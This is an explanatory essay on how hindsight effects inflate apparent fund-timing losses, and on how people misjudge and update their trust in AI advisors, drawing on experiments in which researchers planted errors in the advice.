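Chasing past returns can create a gap between a fund's return and an investor's even when it costs the investor nothing. Take the same fund and investor, but suppose everyone expects the fund to earn 5% in its second year, and it does. The fund's time-weighted return is then 12.2% a year and the investor's dollar-weighted return is 6.4%, a gap of 5.8 points. The $900 earned exactly what the investor expected, and it was added too late to earn the first year's 20%. So about half of the original 11.4-point gap would have appeared even if the second year had met expectations.

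Simon Hayley explains the cause in *Measuring Investors' Historical Returns* (2014). The dollar-weighted return is a weighted average of each period's return, and the weights depend on how much money is in the fund at the start of each period. If the investor adds nothing, the two years count about equally. Adding $900 cuts the first year's weight to about 9%, although the original $100 still earned 20% that year.

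Money flows can affect the dollar-weighted return in two ways. If investors add money before poor returns, they have more invested when those returns arrive, and they end up poorer. If they add money after good returns, those returns get less weight in the calculation, but nobody's wealth changes. Hayley calls the second effect a hindsight bias, and later writers call it the hindsight effect.

A saver who ignores performance can also have a gap between their return and the fund's. Someone who puts $100 into the fund at the start of each year earns a dollar-weighted return of 10.0% a year if the fund gains 20% and then 5%, while the fund itself returns 12.2%. If the 5% year comes first, the same deposits earn 14.6% a year, and the fund's return is still 12.2%.

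Hayley compares the effect to a gambler who quits while ahead. If a player always tosses a fair coin twice, the average share of heads is 50%. If the player instead stops whenever the first toss is a head, half of the games end with 100% heads, a quarter with 50%, and a quarter with 0%. The average across games rises to 62.5%, even though the player cannot predict the coin.

Before Hayley's paper, researchers had treated the whole gap as a measure of timing. In 2007 Ilia Dichev found that dollar-weighted returns on the older US stock exchanges were 1.3 points a year below buy-and-hold returns from 1926 to 2002, and on the Nasdaq exchange 5.3 points below from 1973 to 2002. Dichev concluded that poor timing had greatly reduced what investors earned. Hayley reworked the data for the older exchanges with a procedure that separates the two effects:

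1. Assume that every month earns the long-run average return and that nobody adds or withdraws money. The two kinds of return are then equal.
2. Insert the first month's actual return and recalculate the dollar-weighted return. Then insert the first month's actual flow and recalculate again.
3. Repeat for every later month.
4. Add up the changes caused by inserting flows, which give the hindsight effect, and those caused by inserting returns, which give the effect of timing.

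The procedure can separate bad timing from hindsight because it adds each flow while all later returns are still set at the average, so the flow can only change the weight of returns already earned. Any loss from bad timing appears later, when the actual poor returns replace the average. In 1929, investors added new money equal to 9.4% of their holdings. The procedure counts the heavy losses on that money over the next three years as bad timing. But the new money also reduced the weight of the strong returns of the late 1920s, which the procedure counts as hindsight.

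Over the whole period, the hindsight effect accounted for 0.95 points of a 1.26-point gap, and bad timing for 0.21. (The parts don't add up exactly because monthly figures were converted to annual ones.) The split depends somewhat on the assumptions. When Hayley assumed that future flows would match their historical average rather than be zero, the cost of bad timing fell to 0.04 points.

### How much the correction leaves

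Hayley's data came from stock exchanges, where the flows are dividends, share issues and buybacks. Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction for the mutual funds in Morningstar's 2025 study, in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*. Morningstar, which summarized its study in *The More Investors Traded, the Less Their Average Dollar Made*, found that the average dollar earned 7.0% a year over the decade to 2024, compared with 8.2% for the funds. Fulkerson and colleagues attributed 0.10 points a year, about a twelfth of the gap, to poor timing. On $10,000 invested for ten years, losing 0.10 points a year comes to about $200, compared with about $2,300 for the full 1.2 points.

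Fulkerson and colleagues had reached a similar result for an earlier decade. According to CXO Advisory's *Don't Mind the Gap?*, Morningstar had reported a gap of 1.7 points for 2013 to 2022, and their 2024 draft attributed 0.03 points of it to timing. Nobody has published the same correction for the decade to 2025, but the sample in their later study includes nine of those ten years, so most of that gap probably has the same cause.

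Riley (2026), who coauthored the paper, explains the result in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* by imagining a market in which every fund's performance is random. Investors who chased past returns there would tend to have a large gap, but chasing would not be expected to change their wealth, which would depend only on future returns. The real fund market is fairly close to this, since past returns are weak predictors of later ones. Riley limits the claim to investors as a group. Some investors, and the investors in some funds, may still lose a good deal.

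In *Hindsight effect*, Muñoz and Vicente estimated a larger loss. They applied Hayley's procedure fund by fund to US stock funds from 1990 to 2016, which reduced the apparent loss from 1.80 to 0.71 points a year, still seven times the figure from Fulkerson and colleagues. The two studies cover different funds and years, and Muñoz and Vicente's period includes the technology boom of the late 1990s and the crash that followed.

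Their 0.71 may also be too high. *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects* (Hayley, 2019) found that using the average return from the same sample, as the original procedure does, adds another bias toward finding bad timing. The two-year example suggests why. The fund's average return over both years was 3.9%, so after a 20% gain the second year had to be below average. Money added between the two years was bound to look badly timed, even though the investor could not have known the average in advance.

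The hindsight effect also changes how to read comparisons between groups. In 2007 Friesen and Sapp found a gap of about 1.6 points a year for US stock funds, and it was about twice as wide for funds that charge a sales commission (a load) as for those that don't. Padmanabhan and colleagues broadly confirmed this and extended it to 2016. They estimated that investors in US stock and sector funds with loads lost 1.12 points a year more to bad timing than those in funds without loads, or $10.8 billion in 2016 alone. These estimates count the whole extra gap as lost money. But stronger chasing of past returns widens the gap whether or not it loses investors money, and in Keswani and Stolin's British data, clients of commission-paid independent advisors chased past returns most strongly.

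Friesen and Sapp also found the widest gap, 0.38 points a month, in the tenth of funds with the best risk-adjusted returns, compared with 0.07 in the worst tenth. Investors in the best funds may have timed their purchases unusually badly, but one would also expect such a gap if much of the money arrived after the good returns. A similar explanation could account for Ptak's finding on volatility. If the fund in the example had gained 8% in its first year instead of 20%, and then earned the expected 5%, the same $900 deposit would have produced a gap of 1.2 points rather than 5.8.

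Morningstar has changed how it describes the gap over the years. *Mind the Gap 2023* (2023) said that poorly timed purchases and sales cost investors about a fifth of the return they could have had. Morningstar's account of the 2025 study called the gap "a rather persistent cost" but acknowledged disagreement about the causes. Fulkerson and colleagues published their critique in May 2026, and Ptak's study followed in August. Ptak does not answer them directly or offer a corrected figure, but he accepts that someone who buys a fund after a sharp rise has not lost the earlier gains, since the money earns whatever comes next, and this concedes much of Hayley's point. He still advises investors to narrow the gap by trading less. That may be good advice for other reasons, but a narrower gap does not by itself show that investors are better off.

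### What the money earned elsewhere

A second objection is that the gap leaves out what investors earn on money after they withdraw it from a fund. In Advisor Perspectives' *The Trial of Barry Ritholtz* (2025), the economist Michael Edesess imagines two people who each put $10,000 into an index fund that returns 5%, 10% and 5% in successive years. Both sell after the first year and buy back after the second. In between, one holds cash that earns nothing and the other makes 20% on another investment. Both have a dollar-weighted return of 5%, compared with the fund's 6.6%, so their gap is the same. But the first ends with $11,025 and the second with $13,230. Staying in the fund would have produced about $12,130, so the first lost roughly $1,100 by leaving and the second gained roughly $1,100.

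Moving in and out of the market at random has a cost of its own, so Edesess's further claim that no trade can be badly timed if markets are unpredictable is too strong. *The cost of uninformed market timing* (2025) proves that for almost any timing strategy without real forecasting ability, there is a strategy that keeps a constant share of the money in the market and has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of wealth. The estimated cost of timing without forecasting ability is about 2% a year.

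For example, an investor who holds only stocks one year and only cash the next takes all the risk in a single year. Someone who keeps 71% in stocks both years bears about the same total risk, because good and bad years partly cancel, but earns about 1.4 times as much extra return over cash. Riley's imaginary world leaves out this cost because its investors only switch between funds with the same prospects. The 2% also applies to one person following a timing strategy, while Fulkerson and colleagues measured investors as a group, in which one person's exit can offset another's entry.

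Ptak estimates that the average dollar invested in the bitcoin ETFs launched in January 2024 lost 5.8% a year up to June 2026, while the funds themselves gained 8.5%. The largest sums arrived after bitcoin had risen sharply, and investors withdrew money after it fell. Part of the 14-point gap is a hindsight effect, since late buyers could not have had the early gains. But the average dollar still lost money, so cash would have done better. Two and a half years of returns on one volatile asset cannot show whether buyers could have foreseen the loss.

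### The same mistake with an AI's record

The arithmetic carries over to AI advice, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an AI's true accuracy is 80%. In the first month a user asks it 10 questions and it has a lucky run, with nine answers right and one half right, for a score of 95%. The user is impressed and asks 90 questions in the second month, when the AI scores its usual 80%. The plain average of the two monthly scores is 87.5%. If each month counts in proportion to the number of questions, the use-weighted accuracy is

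(10 × 95% + 90 × 80%) / 100 = 81.5%

The AI's answers in the second month were as good as they normally are. The first month's accuracy was higher because of luck, which the user could not have carried over to the second month's questions. A manager who compared the two figures would therefore be wrong to conclude that the user lost six points of accuracy by relying on the AI at the wrong time. The user may have expected too much, but asking more questions did no harm unless there was a better way to answer them.

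Whether relying more on the AI helped or hurt depends on how well the user would have done alone. For a user who is right 70% of the time, giving the AI 80 more questions than in the first month produced about eight more right answers. For a user who is right 85% of the time, it produced about four fewer. The gap between 87.5% and 81.5% is the same for both users, much as Edesess's two investors had the same gap but very different amounts of money.

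A sound measure therefore starts from each change in reliance and counts only what happens afterwards:

gain in right answers = additional questions given to the AI × (AI's later accuracy − accuracy of the alternative)

Relying less on an AI reduces the number of right answers when the AI is more accurate than the user. If a user takes back 50 questions from an AI that is right 80% of the time and answers them with 70% accuracy, they get five fewer right. Both accuracies have to be measured on the same questions, because people who have gained confidence in an AI may start giving it harder work. Its score will then fall even if it is still much better than they are at that work.

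Averaging the experience of many users can mislead in a similar way. Suppose everyone who tries this AI asks one question, gives up if the answer is wrong, and otherwise asks one more. The share of correct answers each user sees will average 72%, although the AI's accuracy was 80% throughout. This is Hayley's coin game in reverse, because the users quit when they are behind.

The losses from leaving an AI advisor are the hardest to measure. Once a user stops asking, there is usually no record of what the AI would have answered, just as fund data don't show what investors did with the money they withdrew. An organization can fill this gap by running the AI in the background on questions its staff answer themselves and scoring both sets of answers. For robo-advisors (automated services that recommend or manage investments), researchers can instead calculate what a client would have earned by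 leaving the account alone.

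## Whether users find out if the AI was right

People can chase performance only if they can see it. Mutual funds publish a value every trading day, so anyone who owns one can follow its record. Someone who asks an AI about a rash or a tax form has no such figure to check and may never learn whether the answer was right.

Users learn more slowly when they rarely find out whether the AI was right, because the updating formula can count only the answers whose correctness they discover. Someone with a prior strength of 10 who asks an AI 100 questions should give the record 91% of the weight if they learn every result, but only a third if they learn five. If they learn none, they should keep their initial opinion, however long they have used the system.

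### How soon and how clearly results arrive

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways feedback fails outside the laboratory. It may come too late to learn from, as with financial, dietary or career advice. The outcome may depend on much besides the advice, as with a job application or a business decision. Or feedback may never come, as with many historical, political and interpersonal questions. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) adds that some decisions themselves prevent feedback. For example, a college that follows a model's advice to reject an applicant cannot observe how that applicant would have done.

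Common uses of AI advice differ widely on both speed and clarity:

| Use | When a result arrives | How well it shows whether the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Seconds or minutes | Well if the code crashes, less well if it runs with a hidden error |
| A fact the user can look up | Minutes, if the user checks | Well |
| Weather forecast | Hours or days | Well |
| Medical advice | Days to years | Often poorly, because many patients would have recovered anyway |
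| Job application or business decision | Weeks or months | Poorly, because many other things affect the outcome |
| Long-term investment | Years | Poorly, because luck plays a large part |
| Advice to reject an applicant | Never | Not at all |
| Advice about a relationship | Often never | Poorly, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out |

Even fast feedback can mislead users about an AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI writes 100 pieces of code, of which 80 are correct, 10 crash and 10 run but produce wrong results. A programmer who counts only crashes as failures will put its accuracy at 90%. People who look up only the answers that seem odd will probably underestimate its accuracy, because those answers are the most likely to be wrong.

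Users also tend to get the least feedback where they need it most. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI systems about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to spot mistakes themselves.

### Five conversations, with and without the answers

Jones and colleagues tested what people learn about an AI advisor with and without seeing the correct answers. In four experiments with 1,057 participants in total, people first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards.

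The researchers told the AI which answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always defended the correct answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

| Experiment and advisor | People | Correct answers shown? | Followed helpful advisor | Followed mixed advisor | Followed unhelpful advisor |
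|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants saw the correct answers, they followed a helpful AI much more often than an unhelpful one. When they didn't see them, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the AI's influence. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be chance. The first two experiments took place at different times, so differences between their participants could explain the contrast in results. The third experiment ruled out that explanation by randomly assigning people to see the answers or not.

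Overall reliance varied with the choice of the last question. The first two experiments ended with a question on which the participant felt unsure, and even when the advisor had just been wrong four times, 61% of people who knew its record followed its advice. The third ended with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%.

In the third experiment, the AI defended a wrong answer in every final conversation, so the 67% is the share of people whom a previously reliable advisor talked out of a right answer. All of them over-relied, judging by the results, but many may have been reasonable given the odds beforehand, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who knew this would have had good grounds to defer to an advisor with four correct answers out of four.

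In the fourth experiment, when participants initially disagreed with the AI in their first conversation, before it had any track record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. In the first experiment, reliance on the mixed advisor fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations as participants learned of its errors. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in an AI rather than gain it. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence against any gain, since reliance had little room to rise from 83%. In an exploratory comparison that accounted for how often the AI was right in these disagreements, reliance rose from 74% to 90%.

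People who never saw the answers still noticed some of the AI's mistakes. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it was right but only 48% when it was wrong. In the second experiment, participants estimated that the unhelpful advisor had been wrong more often than the helpful one, yet they followed both equally in the last conversation. They could doubt a particular claim without becoming warier of the advisor, perhaps because they were too unsure of their own answer to count the disagreement as the advisor's error.

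The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisors. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including conversations in which participant and advisor agreed from the start. A helpful record also raised reliance on the AI but made no clear difference for humans. The comparison does not show that people would prefer an AI to a doctor or an accountant, because the human advisors were other participants. The researchers assigned them a side at random, so about half the time they had to argue against their own earlier answer, and their typical message was a quarter as long as the AI's.

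Other features of the design limit how well the findings generalize. The first three experiments used students at one American university, nobody earned money for being right, and each participant had only five short conversations with the advisor. The AI's errors were also planted, and ordinary mistakes might be easier or harder to notice. It is unclear whether people would learn more over months of use.

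### When a bonus comes with the feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. Their participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random. Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers.

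In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong. People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about four times out of five. If right and wrong advice were equally common, people with the chatbot would still average about 51%, slightly better than people without it.

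The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy by giving one group 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and telling them immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. Because the same group received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

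Much of the improvement probably came from extra effort rather than from learning about the chatbot. On a puzzle where the chatbot was unavailable, the paid group got 64.2% right, compared with 42.4% in the other group. The chatbot's errors were random, so people could not use earlier results to predict which advice would be wrong next. They also accepted slightly more of its good advice (92.2%, up from 87.6%), whereas they would have accepted less if they had merely lost trust in it. Most likely, they worked through more of the puzzles themselves. Jones and colleagues' third experiment is better evidence on feedback alone, because it offered no bonuses.

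The paid group still followed most of the wrong advice. They averaged 63.3% with the chatbot available, about the same as without it, so a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them much. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon but not a complete account of how people use AI.

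### What people use in place of results

When people don't find out whether an AI was right, they judge it partly by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again, with advice from a model and no feedback. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel confident about. In those cases, the model matched the majority's prediction 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group, but it was right 70% of the time in every group.

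Everyone then got identical advice on ten cases people tend to be unsure about. Those who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's prediction more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's overall accuracy, and agreement no longer had a clear effect.

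Agreement can be a sensible guide for people who know the subject. On two-choice questions, if a user is right with probability p, an AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

expected agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 56%. A user who is guessing will agree with each half the time, so agreement won't show which is better. A user who is right only 40% of the time will agree with the better AI on 42% of questions and with the worse one on 48%, and so will tend to favor the worse one. These figures assume that the user's mistakes are independent of the AI's, which isn't true when they tend to make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on models with the same biases as their own.

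In Jones and colleagues' study, participants were right about half the time, and the AI agreed with them in exactly two of the first four conversations, whatever its accuracy, so they could not use agreement to judge how accurate it was. Earlier experiments with human advisors, which Jones and colleagues cite, found that people could sometimes distinguish good advisors from bad ones without feedback. People who know a subject well may do better than these participants did.

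How an AI presents its answer also affects people's judgment. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, an AI that gave wrong answers changed 42% of final answers when it could argue its case and 17% when it only stated its answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail and tone of AI responses to factual claims and opinions. Among 304 people, responses with many facts, figures and citations and a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. A highly confident tone also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but was less effective at making them change sides.

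Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident in their own decisions when the AI showed high certainty than when it showed low certainty, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Whether the certainty level came with an explanation made no difference. But users cannot tell whether the AI is right more often when it shows more certainty unless they learn the outcomes.

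Simply using an AI can raise confidence in it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive AI advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

In a companion experiment, researchers secretly removed an important step from the AI's advice, then let 200 people choose whether to see the advice. Only 15% of the plans made with the advice included that step, compared with 30% of those made without it. Some of this difference may reflect who chose to see the advice. Overall, the plans made with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 27% for the others, so people could easily see what the AI had added but not what it had left out.

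## How beliefs move after the AI's successes and failures

Some users find out how each answer turned out, as when a programmer's code crashes or a volunteer in an experiment sees the correct answer after every question. They can still misjudge the AI. They may change their estimate of its accuracy too much or too little after each result, or see a pattern in chance results. Only those who react too strongly or see false streaks are chasing performance. Experiments mostly find that people react too weakly on average, but that individuals differ greatly.

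### Reading streaks

People misread sequences of chance events in two opposite ways. The hot-hand fallacy is the belief that a run of successes makes another success more likely when it does not. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely, as when a roulette player bets on black after several reds. Earlier research suggests that people tend to expect a run to continue when they attribute it to skill or intention, and to reverse when they attribute it to chance. They could expect either from an AI, since it is a machine that many people treat as if it had intentions.

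Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested this with 900 people. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight results, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the ninth result being a success. One group learned that the results came from an AI's predictions of whether share prices would rise or fall, another that they came from a person's predictions, and a third that they came from rolls of a die against a fixed but unknown threshold. The analysis covers 810 people, because the researchers dropped the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%.

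The sequences came in pairs that differed in only one respect. Writing 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, one pair was

1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0

The results change at the same points in both, but the first has six successes and the second has two. If a participant counts on success after the first and not after the second, the success rate must be the reason. Another pair was

1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 and 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1

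Both sequences have six successes, but one starts with a streak of four and the other ends with one. A participant who treats them differently is responding to the order. Without such pairs, the effect of order would be hard to separate from the effect of the success rate, because a sequence that ends in a streak of successes usually has a high success rate.

| Source of the sequence | Change in the share counting on success when most results were successes rather than failures | Change when successes came late rather than early |
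|---|---|---|
| Human | +61 points | Close to zero |
| AI | +56 points | Close to zero |
| Dice | +30 points | −14 points |

Participants responded most to a human's success rate, slightly less to an AI's and much less to the dice. The difference between the AI and the human is uncertain. It was not statistically significant in a simple comparison of the two groups, but it was highly significant in a regression on all 19,440 decisions. The regression result probably looks more certain than it should, because the model accounts for differences in people's general optimism but not in how strongly they react to success.

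Participants responded to streaks almost identically for the AI and the human, and showed no hot-hand fallacy for either. In the regression, late successes made people slightly less likely to count on the AI. Participants showed a clear gambler's fallacy only with the dice. No streak was longer than five, however, and an earlier study that Herold and colleagues cite found that people expect short streaks to reverse but long ones to continue.

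We can't tell from these figures whether people overreacted to the AI, because participants made a yes-or-no choice. Someone whose estimate rises from 45% to 55% changes their answer, and so does someone whose estimate rises from 10% to 90%. Only the dice have a clear right answer. If all six thresholds are equally likely, the chance of another success is about 70% after six successes in eight rolls and about 30% after two. An ideal participant would always count on success in the first case and never in the second, a change of 100 points. The actual change was 30 points, so participants markedly underreacted to the dice.

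Short-term share prices are close to unpredictable, so an AI or a person who got six out of eight right was probably lucky. Relying on a forecaster because of such a record is like choosing a fund for its past returns. But if every forecaster is right half the time, people who count on the next prediction win as often as people who don't, so the mistake does them no harm, as in the random fund market that Riley imagined.

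In a second stage, participants learned how many of their own 24 decisions had been right and chose an AI or a human as the source of one final sequence. The researchers varied this feedback without lying. Most sequences had occurred several times in their data, followed sometimes by a success and sometimes by a failure, so they could pick ninth results that made the most common answers right or wrong. In the AI and human groups, participants with good feedback had about 16 right and those with bad feedback about 8.

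Among people who had judged an AI, 65% chose the AI again after good feedback and 47% after bad. Among those who had judged a human, 25% chose the human again after good feedback and 12% after bad. The effect of feedback did not differ detectably between the two groups. In an unplanned analysis, good feedback made people more likely to stay with their earlier source, so Herold and colleagues' conclusion that feedback did not meaningfully alter the choice of source is too strong. A general preference for the AI had a larger influence. About four-fifths of the people who had seen only dice or only human predictions chose the AI.

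### Half the expected step

To measure overreaction, researchers need people's beliefs stated as numbers and a benchmark for how far those numbers should move. Biswas and colleagues had both in their experiment, which fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar questions, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. Each of the 240 participants worked through ten questions in each of the three tasks, for 7,200 trials in all. On each trial, people either answered the question themselves or handed it to the AI. Either way, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

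On average, people's estimates moved 0.52 times as far as they should have under the benchmark. After the AI makes a mistake, someone who starts at 80% with a prior strength of 10 should lower their estimate by 7.3 percentage points, but at this rate would lower it by about 3.8. When the researchers included people whose advance answers were less consistent, the ratio fell only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.49.

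Slow updating can lead people to rely too much on a bad system. Suppose someone expects the grammar assistant to be right 70% of the time, again with a strength of 10, and then sees it get three of ten answers right. The benchmark estimate is 50%, but a person who moves half as far ends up near 60%, twice the assistant's actual accuracy.

The benchmark may be too demanding, because it is based on people's advance answers about how much one result would sway them. If they exaggerate in those answers, they will seem to underreact later even if their actual reactions are sensible. The researchers got similar results with assumed strengths of 5, 10 and 20, but they tried these only for participants whose advance answers they could not use, so this check does not rule out the problem.

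### Most estimates did not move at all

An average update of half the right size could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that some people move fully and others not at all. Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026) to find out which. Participants reported exactly the same estimate as before after 67.3% of the results, and only 23.6% of the changes were five points or more.

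They then recalculated the updating rate while leaving out more and more of the unmoved estimates:

| Estimates included | Rate relative to the benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Excluding task records best described as flat | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Only task records with at least two changes | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| Only estimates that changed | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.08 |

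Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from the last row that people update almost perfectly once they pay attention, because the calculation selects cases by their outcome. In an invented example, each of five successes should raise a person's estimate by 4 points, but their private estimate rises by only 2. They move the slider only when the change reaches 10 points, so they leave it alone four times and then move it by 10. Over all five results, they move it half as far as they should. Yet the one report that changes moves two and a half times as far as the benchmark for that result, although the person underreacts throughout.

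The 0.95 therefore describes the reports that changed and doesn't measure how people learn. An unmoved slider is also ambiguous, because the person may have learned nothing, changed their mind slightly, rounded to a familiar number or grown tired of the question.

People were more likely to revise their estimate the further a result was from what they had expected, and the size of this gap was the best predictor of revision. They were slightly more likely to revise after an AI's error than after an equally surprising success. They revised more often at the start of a task, after about 37% of the first three results compared with around 30% of later ones. General traits such as knowledge of AI did not predict whose estimates would stay the same.

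People who never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy had no less reason to do so than everyone else, since their expectations were about as far from the results on average. By the end of a task, their estimates were still an average of 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for people who had changed their estimates at least once.

A related experiment found that people were similarly reluctant to revise their beliefs about the question the AI was answering, rather than about the AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise. Participants who already put the chance above about 62% hardly changed their estimate after a verdict of "over 21". Participants revised most when the verdict contradicted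 a firm opinion, although under the usual form of Bayes' rule, estimates near 0% or 100% should be the hardest to shift.

### Evidence of overreaction to the latest result

The main evidence against general underreaction comes from research on automated aids in the workplace. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed three experiments in which 240 students identified ships on a display with help from an automated advisor. After each of 120 or 160 ships, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the advisor's next answer would be right. In seven of the eight conditions, the advisor's accuracy changed partway through without warning, in one case from 90% to 30%.

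On average the students' estimates followed these changes slowly and never fully caught up. Yet the latest result also had a large effect on each estimate. Strickland and colleagues compared several explanations and found that one with two speeds of learning fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. In this model a person keeps two running estimates and revises both after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

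In this model, a person keeps a slow and a fast running estimate of the advisor's accuracy, with right answers again counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0. Each estimate has a fixed learning rate, which is equivalent to a forgetting factor of one minus that rate. In the condition where the advisor's accuracy began at 90% and later fell to 75%, the slow rate averaged 0.03, equivalent to a memory of about 33 results, and the fast rate averaged 0.35, equivalent to about three. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are more than 31 points apart.

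With these averages, someone who starts at 80% would report the following:

| Results so far | Two-speed model | Bayesian benchmark (strength 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One miss | 78% | 73% |
| Two misses | 34% | 67% |
| Two misses, then a success | 76% | 69% |

A person who reacted at these average rates would underreact to the first miss, overreact heavily to the second and recover after a single success. Because the rates are averages over different students, no individual may have followed this exact path. But it shows how a person can be slow to learn an advisor's long-run accuracy and still react sharply to a short run of errors.

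Some of this sensitivity is useful when an advisor's accuracy can change suddenly, as it did here. But the two-speed model also fitted best in the condition where accuracy stayed at 75% throughout, and the swings there were unwarranted. Each block of ships contained a preset number of right answers, so a right answer made the next one slightly less likely to be right.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict with Biswas and colleagues. The ship experiments reset the slider to 50% before every estimate, so the students had to move it each time. If a slider starts at the previous answer, it is easier to leave it there, and small changes of mind go unrecorded. The analysis also excluded 20 students, some for giving long runs of identical extreme answers and others for leaving the slider at 50% more than half the time. In the other experiment, some of them might have counted as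 people who never changed their answer.

The two sets of findings also overlap more than a reader would expect from their headline figures. Biswas and colleagues tested which of 13 models best described each person's ten estimates in a task, for the 656 task records they could classify. A model with no updating fit best in 233 records, and the four models that give recent results more weight than old ones fit best in a combined 238. Most of those 238 were best described by a model that allows different learning rates for good and bad news. Ten estimates are too few to identify a person's method reliably. In simulations, the procedure correctly identified the good-and-bad-news model only 40% of the time and the no-updating model 60% of the time.

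Herold and colleagues found that late successes did not raise expectations of the AI, perhaps because participants saw all eight results at once. The students judging ships saw results one at a time and had to remember the earlier ones. People may overweight the latest result mainly when they cannot see the complete record, though no experiment here directly compares the two ways of showing results.

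### Why some errors count for more

Users react more strongly to some errors than to others, whereas the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark treats all errors alike. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a school mathematics problem. They then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on another problem and let them revise their prediction. Participants lowered their estimate more when ChatGPT had failed a problem that people find easy, and raised it more when ChatGPT had solved one that people find hard.

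The version of ChatGPT in the experiment got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and its mistakes had no relation to how hard people found a problem. A mistake on an easy problem was therefore no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one. The participants' reasoning would be sound if applied to a student, since a student who cannot do easy sums will rarely manage hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux tested a model from 2022, and the same reasoning would be better justified for any system whose errors are more common on problems people find hard.

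People also judge an error by how understandable it seems. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. The mistakes came from pairs of answers that other parents had rated equally useless, but one answer in each pair was closer to what a sensible person might say. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. The stranger mistakes reduced participants' estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the more understandable ones did. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Papenmeier et al., 2026) likewise found that people thought a model less accurate when its errors came on tasks labeled "easy".

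Two users with equally firm opinions can react very differently to a single mistake, depending on which question the AI got wrong. One absurd mistake by a good system may reduce a user's confidence more than several plausible mistakes by a poor one.

### Carrying an opinion into the next task

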